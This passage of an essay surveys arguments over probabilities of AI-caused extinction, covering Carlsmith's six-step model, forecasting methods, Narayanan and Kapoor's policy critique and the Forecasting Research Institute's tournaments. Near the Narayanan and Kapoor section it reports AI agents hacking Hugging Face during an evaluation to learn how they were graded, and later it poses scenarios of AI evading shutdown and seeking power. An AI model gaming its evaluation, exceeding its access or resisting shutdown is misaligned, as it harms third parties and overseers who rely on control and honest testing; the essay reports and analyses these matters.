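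The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thought the report encouraged readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when they should ask how it would reach a state where catastrophe was extremely unlikely. A world that has avoided disaster so far may still contain many developers who could cause one later. Lifland's estimate was 30% for the report's full chain of steps, and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

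Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He accepted that the other routes made his 5% a lower bound, though he doubted they accounted for more than about half the risk. He also pointed out that a short chain has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many things must go wrong. As a check, he redid the estimate with three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He admitted this was weak evidence, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

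The other evidence is mixed, but at least two people did not accept the product of their own step probabilities as their overall estimate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most pessimistic reviewer after Soares, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put his overall estimate at 65%. One superforecaster gave probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but an overall estimate of 15%.

The superforecasters' fivefold gap is less persuasive evidence of a bias in one direction, because multiplying medians can err in either direction. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith noted that multiplying the final medians gives 0.2%. But the median for each step can come from a different person, so the product need not match anyone's beliefs. In the first round, the six medians multiply to 0.9%, three times the median total of 0.3%, so the gap went the other way.

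### Rob Bensinger asks for the total directly

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, thought no sound method could plausibly produce a figure as low as 5%. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that it meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and asked what evidence could ever raise the figure if the existing evidence had not. He also thought effective altruists tended to publish numbers at the low end of what they believed.

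Another commenter defended the chain, saying that forecasters often break questions up like this because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and thinking through each step corrects for that. But the longest chain this commenter could remember using had four steps, not six.

Bensinger claimed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a more than 10% chance of humanity losing much of its future because of unsolved technical problems with AI. Rohin Shah doubted this and offered to bet. They discussed settling the matter with a survey, and Bensinger ran one in 2021. In 2023 he made a chart for comparing people's views on AI. The survey and chart were both attempts to get people to answer the same questions, but they don't help explain why two people's answers differ, as Carlsmith's steps do.

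### Alex Bates's case that the average misleads

Other researchers soon treated Carlsmith's chain as the standard model. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes an appendix that matches its own claims to his premises. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, searched two online forums for models of AI risk with a probability at each step and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it.

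Bates used the same chain to argue that people were overestimating the risk. In an essay for a contest run by the philanthropic FTX Future Fund, Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their answers suggested a risk between 10% and 50%. Bates then treated the probability of each step as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through the chain. This gave a "best estimate" of 1.6% for a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, and a better-than-even chance that the true risk was below 3%.

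A smaller example shows how this can happen. Take a chain of two steps, and suppose the probability of each is either 10% or 90%, but we don't know which. There are four equally likely worlds:

| First step | Second step | Risk in that world |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The average risk is 25%, but it is below 10% in three of the four worlds. One low probability in a chain makes the product low, so a long chain will produce many low-risk worlds and a few high-risk ones. Bates thought people should therefore put more effort into finding out which kind of world they live in.

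That seems right as advice about research, but it doesn't show that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. Someone who must bet without knowing which of the four worlds is real should use the average, 25%. The choice of summary figure also makes a large difference for the twelve reviewers, whose mean estimate of 17% is about six times their median.

The effect also depends on the uncertainties about each step being independent. If hard alignment problems usually come with weak institutions, the probabilities of the two steps in the example will tend to be both low or both high. In the extreme case, only the 1% and 81% worlds remain, and the average rises to 41%. Bates acknowledged that the result held only under quite specific assumptions about the model's structure.

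The survey respondents' direct estimates also roughly matched the products of their steps, which is some evidence against a large multiple-stage fallacy. Experts and non-experts differed mainly on whether people could stop a misbehaving AI that had already gained some resources. Non-experts put the chance that people would fail at about 50%, while experts put it at 75%. This is close to the step that separated Carlsmith from the superforecasters, and Bates considered it the best early way to tell a high-risk world from a low-risk one.

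### From 2.76% to 17.42% on the same eleven claims

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, uses a longer list. His "Doom Train" has eleven claims, including that AGI isn't coming soon, that intelligence brings moral goodness and that aligning superintelligence is tractable. He argues that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one of them.

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Liam Robins, a student at George Washington University, put a probability on most of the claims and combined them to get 30.63%. He then multiplied that by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried too, which gave him 2.76%.

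0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276

The last three numbers multiply to 0.09, so Robins would have reported 9% even if the eleven claims had made doom certain, as one commenter more or less pointed out. Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor applies to odds, not to a probability. Applying them to the odds gives 3.8% from the same inputs.

Robins's figure was not very stable in conversation either. He later reworked the claims to get 37.5%, which the same multipliers turned into 3.38%. During a debate with Shapira, published as the podcast *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins went from 3% to 8% after they argued about whether insiders' apparent calm meant anything and he revised his multipliers.

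Robins (2026) reassessed the claims fourteen months after the first post, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He had become more pessimistic about intelligence bringing goodness, because capable AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong. But he was more optimistic that people could catch a misaligned AGI, because a series of non-catastrophic incidents had drawn the attention of companies and officials. Overall, the estimate from the claims rose from 37.5% to 42.22%.

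With the old multipliers, that would have moved his headline from 3.38% to 3.8%. But he had decided that they were a mistake. He dropped two of them and replaced the third with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to a superforecaster estimate of 0.88% and 40% to his own:

(0.6 × 0.88%) + (0.4 × 42.22%) = 17.42%

If Robins had kept his old answers to the claims and changed only this last calculation, his estimate would have been 15.5%. Nearly all of the fivefold increase therefore came from how much he deferred to other people, and very little from a year of news about AI. Robins said so plainly, but the two headlines alone don't show it.

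The 0.88% is also an estimate for a different event, a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Robins called the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". A weight of 80% would have made his headline estimate about 9%, and a weight of 40% would have made it about 26%.

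## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that extinction probabilities cannot guide policy

No fact about the world prevented Robins from jumping from about 3% to 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should not act on numbers like these. The two Princeton computer scientists called forecasts of extinction from AI "far too unreliable to be useful for policy", though they did not object to them as an academic exercise and thought companies might find them helpful.

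Critics of p(doom) often conflate three complaints: that the figures are meaningless, that nobody can verify them, and that they are a bad basis for law. One can be true even if another is false. A juror can think a defendant is probably guilty, and mean something by it, even if nobody ever learns the truth. A criminal court still shouldn't convict on "probably". Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that the figures are a bad basis for law, partly because nobody can verify them. They don't think the figures are meaningless, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a one-off event.

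### Past cases, causal models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and they find only three ways to try.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

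One reader of the essay proposed another reference class, encounters between human societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That comparison suggests a high risk, while the history of new technologies, none of which has caused human extinction, suggests a low one. More data about either won't settle which is the better match for AI.

A forecaster can also work from a model of how the event would come about. This works fairly well for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and can extrapolate from these how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. For AI, several researchers have tried to predict how much computation AGI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if they are right, their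 predictions don't show how likely people are to lose control of AGI.

Carlsmith's six steps resemble a causal model and showed where people disagreed, but he still had to judge the probability of each one. The essay's objection therefore applies to his six numbers as much as to a single estimate.

Good data don't guarantee a good extrapolation. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the curve fits death tolls across only three orders of magnitude, and extinction is about seven orders of magnitude beyond that range. If the true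 curve bends downwards very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower, and future technology could raise or lower it.

That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's intuition might be good, but the number alone is no reason for anyone else to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that such numbers vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

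*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* found no single best method, but recommended wider use of structured ways to collect judgements, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise. It also found that researchers often cited figures from badly executed studies when sounder ones existed. These findings are a reason to choose estimates carefully, though even a careful Delphi study of extinction would still collect opinions.

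### Why nobody can score the forecast

A forecaster with no model could still point to a good record. To see what a record would have to show, take two people who forecast extinction by 2100, one at 1% and the other at 10%:

| Outcome | Brier score of the 1% forecast | Brier score of the 10% forecast | What the outcome favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1%, by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1 |
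| Humanity dies out | 0.98 | 0.81 | 10%, by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1 |

The last column shows the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened. If humanity survived, someone who had trusted them equally would be 52% confident in the one who said 1%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 survivals in a row, each of a separate danger for which they gave these same two forecasts. Extinction would distinguish between them much faster, but no one would be left to compare the forecasts.

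Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores on ordinary questions can't show which forecasters exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The second forecaster is less accurate, but it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure of seeing this in their Brier scores. It would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. They conclude that a tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

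That claim is too strong. A trillion questions are needed only if the two forecasters answer different questions, because luck then outweighs a tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough, because the cautious forecaster expects eight events to happen and only about four do. A patient tournament organiser could find 800 unlikely events, such as individual bank failures or dam collapses.

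But the resulting track record would be on banks and dams, not AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe this prediction. Their argument that a track record can't establish the reliability of a p(doom) depends much more on this difficulty of transferring skill between subjects than on the trillion questions.

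Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that the public can still hold people to account on nearer questions. If AI progress keeps surprising someone, she argued, we should probably trust them less when they say that AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, but they worry about how the questions define their terms. More than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science.

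Hickman also sees value in tracking how a crowd's estimate changes. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd gave 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. The crowd's Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.30 to 0.09 over those three dates, so we know it was learning. A crowd's p(doom) could rise as steadily, but nobody could tell whether the forecasters were learning or just becoming more anxious.

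Another of her examples shows, partly by accident, that unverifiable numbers can still be useful. She imagines someone who estimates the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These three numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000 to the total (0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001), ten times the original estimate. The highest figure the person could consistently move to is one in ten thousand. Anyone can find this mistake without waiting to see whether extinction happens, but only because the person gave numbers instead of saying "very unlikely" and then "a bit more likely".

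### Does a one-off event have a probability?

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) responds to people who think that only repeatable events have probabilities. Alexander argues, in part, that numbers are clearer than words, since "very unlikely" could describe humans reaching either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050.

He also argues that a probability doesn't describe how much the speaker knows. We give heads a 50% chance whether we know a coin is fair or know only that it favours one side, but not which. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a number can ask the speaker.

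Alexander's most interesting argument uses the forecasting group Samotsvety as an example. Suppose the group says there is a 17% chance that President Biden will be impeached. Events that its forecasters give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used their figure would do better over the years than one who used a random number. If someone still insists that 17% isn't really a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability", as long as they treat it exactly as they would a probability. His own estimate of the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 was 20%.

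The obvious reply is that his 20% has none of the properties that made the 17% useful, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes this argument. Samotsvety's figure is informative because its members have given 17% to many other events that other people could check, and no such collection exists for extinction. If someone's p(doom) is 30%, no outcome would show that they were wrong. The author concludes that the number gives no information about the world, and that its defenders should either treat it as a rough heuristic and stop multiplying it by the value of the future, or treat it as a serious input to policy and hold it to the standards for one.

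An estimate of p(doom) can be meaningful without a record of settled forecasts behind it, because different estimates imply different behaviour. Someone who puts the risk at 30% should pay far more to reduce it than someone who puts it at 0.1%, though there is no way to find out which person is right. The arguments in *Not Even Wrong* therefore support the complaint that p(doom) is unverifiable, but they don't establish that it is meaningless.

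Alexander's argument is weaker when he writes that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If the options are extinction, takeover without extinction, and neither, the same reasoning gives each a probability of one third. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that every interpretation of probability faces a version of this problem, because the probability of a one-off event depends on how we describe it.

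*Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), from the podcast Increments, disputed all five of Alexander's arguments without defending the view that probabilities are only frequencies. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani, one of the podcast's hosts, prefers to make decisions by criticism. People propose options, look for faults in them, and choose the one that best survives. If several survive, he advises continuing until only one does, which is hard to do under a deadline.

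Even an inaccurate p(doom) is evidence of how much the person giving it worries about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore aggregate figures from surveys like this. But Alexander cites it to show that people outside the big AI companies are worried too, and the survey is evidence of that even if every respondent is wrong about the risk.

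### How far off the numbers could be

An unverifiable number might still be roughly right. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord, a philosopher, asking readers of his book *The Precipice* to take its figures only as "the right order of magnitude". titotal's examples suggest that such estimates may not be accurate even to an order of magnitude.

In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 912 college graduates gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. The researchers then gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. At least one of those answers must be very wrong. Experts are probably less suggestible than the public,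 but they usually give percentages too, and people rarely use percentages for anything much below 1%.

titotal also describes a friend called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes. It would seem arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, so Ed says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Bensinger's objection to Carlsmith's 5%, that it meant being 95% confident of avoiding disaster, is open to the same reply. It is often reasonable to be 95% confident that something dramatic won't happen, even for someone who knows little about it.

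Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5⁶ = 1.6%). Trump won the nomination. Silver had probably treated the stages as independent.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), titotal adds that people who focus on whichever risk looks largest will tend to overestimate it, even if no individual estimate is biased. If ten dangers each have a true probability of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is 1%. A danger with that estimate will top the list.

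Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are probably too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment in AI safety circles. They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters upwards, since a rule like the logarithmic score penalizes a 0% forecast infinitely if the event happens. They qualify this in a footnote, saying that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has an incentive to report the mean, when the median might better match what could be called their true belief. But the mean is the right number for a bet, as Bates's four worlds showed, so reporting it isn't clearly an exaggeration.

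Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters could also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and leave them out. titotal mentions two such reasons: people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and they want to avoid distressing information. All this is good evidence that the errors could be enormous, but much weaker evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

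### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about law also relies on a premise from liberal political theory, that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them. Citing a forecaster's 10% estimate of extinction risk isn't enough unless the forecaster can explain the estimate.

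Narayanan and Kapoor are especially worried about expected-value calculations, which multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it is. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses this kind of reasoning in support of mathematicians working on AI safety. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That calculation depends on how much the work would change the probability, which is even harder to estimate than p(doom). But mathematicians who choose to work on safety aren't restricting anyone's freedom, so Narayanan and Kapoor's standard doesn't count against them.

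The quality of the estimate matters more for some laws than for others. Suppose a law would halve the chance of a £1 trillion disaster, and estimates of that chance run from 0.25% to 12%. If the law costs £1 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.2%, so everyone whose estimate falls in that range should support it. If it costs £20 billion, the threshold is 4%, and the decision depends on whose estimate the government believes. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice fits the cheaper law well, because they want policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible.

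The first comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk if nobody can estimate it. The commenter also suggested that policies should be helpful even if the risk turns out to be high. Hickman similarly asked by how much restrictions would increase the risk and what range of estimates their preferred policies were compatible with.

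This objection succeeds against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Unreliable estimates don't favour inaction, because leaving AI unrestricted is also a choice with unknown consequences. Their preference for inaction comes from their rule that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That rule is a respectable political principle rather than a finding about forecasts, and people make exceptions to it. Another commenter pointed out that if a spaceship landed, we would have no data for estimating p(doom), yet most people would still expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better.

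Narayanan and Kapoor partly addressed this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They repeated that AI risk probabilities lack a foundation, and added that it is also uncertain whether a policy would help or harm, and by how much. For example, limiting who can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. They therefore recommended "no regret" measures that should help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and research on risks.

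They also recommended, more cautiously, some measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control, including open releases of AI models, and said policymakers should be ready to change course. Recommending such measures requires some view of how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, so they still had to judge that probability even though they declined to state one.

By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed their minds about some of the risks. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They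 weren't certain that AI would soon make widespread cyberattacks possible, but thought there was enough evidence to warrant "urgent action".

Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probability for this. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) noted that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's figure of more than 10%. Other critics did, including Shendruk (2026) in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Narayanan and Kapoor based their case for acting on incidents that anyone could investigate, the kind of justification they had asked for in 2024. They also asked governments to act before the size of the danger was known, as their critics had said governments sometimes must.

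## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the attempt to settle the disagreement

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a good record on ordinary questions could make anyone's p(doom) reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute has probably come closest to testing this. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of global disasters and argued about them. Participants also answered questions that would resolve within a few years, so the organisers could later check whether the people who did best on these short-term questions agreed on the long-term ones.

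Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in a post written with the Institute, but the Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the two figures. The experts included AI researchers from leading companies and universities, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. They weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

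### Four stages and a substitute for the outcome

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams, and in the fourth, each mixed team read another's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

The tournament included 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. Some would resolve by 2024 and others not until 2030, 2050 or 2100. A catastrophe again meant one person in ten dying within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

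Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. For example, a participant might think there is a 10% chance that AI causes extinction but expect the median superforecaster to say 0.5%. The participant records both numbers, and the organisers can grade the 0.5% as soon as everybody has answered.

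Someone who wants a good score therefore has to learn how the other side thinks. If the other side is trying to be accurate, studying the evidence also helps in guessing its answers. But this kind of scoring rewards a correct guess just as much when the other side's answer is a shared mistake.

The tournament paid bonuses to people who both predicted others' answers well and wrote persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the best predictors of other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Perhaps people who understand the whole debate worry less, or perhaps people with low estimates found it easy to guess others' answers because about half the group were superforecasters, most of whom also had low estimates.

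### Experts at 3%, superforecasters at 0.38%

These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The experts in the first two rows come from every field, and those in the last two are the AI experts.

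The two groups were further apart on AI than on any other danger, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Extinction makes up about a quarter of the AI experts' probability of catastrophe (3% out of 12%) and a bit under a fifth of the superforecasters' (0.38% out of 2.13%). Dividing medians is risky, but these similar shares suggest that the groups disagreed less about how severe an AI catastrophe would be than about whether one would happen.

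People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Facts about AI can't explain that, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world is in general.

The Institute paid people to persuade each other, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

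Several participants blamed the format. One doubted that anyone learns much about such complex topics from a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

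Other complaints were about who took part. Alexander suspected that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. Peter McCluskey, a participant who thought people were underrating AI, had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could regard recent advances as hype and was unprepared to argue with them.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

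The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results the following March in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The Institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

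Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for concern and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

They argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, that meant extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than what Christiano meant by a ruined future. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count.

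| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of the five-point fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six people in that group lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had moved some probability from extinction to takeover, which didn't count toward the estimate. Only one mentioned something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

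The sceptics' estimates showed five real increases and four decreases. By the end, the most worried sceptic, at 2%, was closer to the least worried member of the other group than to most other sceptics.

The two groups also disagreed about catastrophes that would leave survivors. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose only to 1%, while the concerned group's was 32%.

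### Did they understand each other?

At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists and judged that each group understood the other's views well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive, some of them unlikely. Soares made the same argument against Carlsmith's six steps. The omission matters because the sceptics' own favourite argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. A participant with the alias Teshi called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". Someone who knows an opponent's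 claims about alignment and incentives but not which outcome the opponent treats as the default has missed an important part of the opponent's position.

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But the sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would be wiped out within decades, and the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

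### What would change their minds by 2030

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The Institute turned the best into questions, asking for the chance of each event and the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened. A good crux is an event that a forecaster thinks could happen and that would change their estimate of existential risk if it did.

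Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate rises to 28% if this happens and falls to 15.7% if it doesn't, which made the question a good crux by this project's standards. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to her current 20% (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7). If they didn't, she ought to change her estimate today.

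These are the medians for five of the events:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
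| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| A developer disables an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 30% |

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five researchers (Christiano, Soares, Shah, Ngo and Neel Nanda) halved their estimates, the concerned group would become far less worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. Participants probably expected to be convinced by whatever convinced people they trusted, rather than to simply follow the crowd. At least one of the five, Christiano, has since become more worried.

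Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of existential risk on learning that US growth would average 4% a year until 2030, or that a law would require companies to test AI systems before release.

The best question for bringing the groups together was the one about replication and shutdown, which the evaluation organisation METR, or a similar group, would settle by the end of 2030. Two participants near the middle of the group on this question, with the aliases Blake and Yael, illustrate how much it would help. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

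If evaluators find the capabilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and they end up further apart, by 30.3 points. If evaluators don't find them, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Combining their views gives about a 22% chance that the capabilities turn up, so the gap they should expect is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

That is about one point less than they started with. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing happens, rather than from both moving toward each other.

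A low estimate also limits how much any question can be expected to change a forecaster's mind. The median sceptic, at 0.1%, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Several surprises together might still change people's estimates a lot, but the Institute didn't ask about combinations.

People's predictions of how their own opinions would change may be unreliable. The Institute twice asked participants to estimate the risk if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median was 37% when participants had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour, which was lower than their median if the events didn't happen. Concerned participants also tended to say that new policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but in the same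 weeks three of them lowered theirs because of how governments were responding.

The last event in the table requires power-seeking behaviour, which includes hacking without instructions, and also requires the developer to disable or destroy the system. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might meet the first condition. But even if the whole event clearly occurred, the median sceptic's estimate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. The Institute has continued to look for questions that would change forecasts more, using trees of conditional forecasts.

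### The next thousand years

The groups were much closer on a wider set of disasters over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 on a 10-point scale, all because of AI. The two groups spread their probability very differently over time:

| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
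| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
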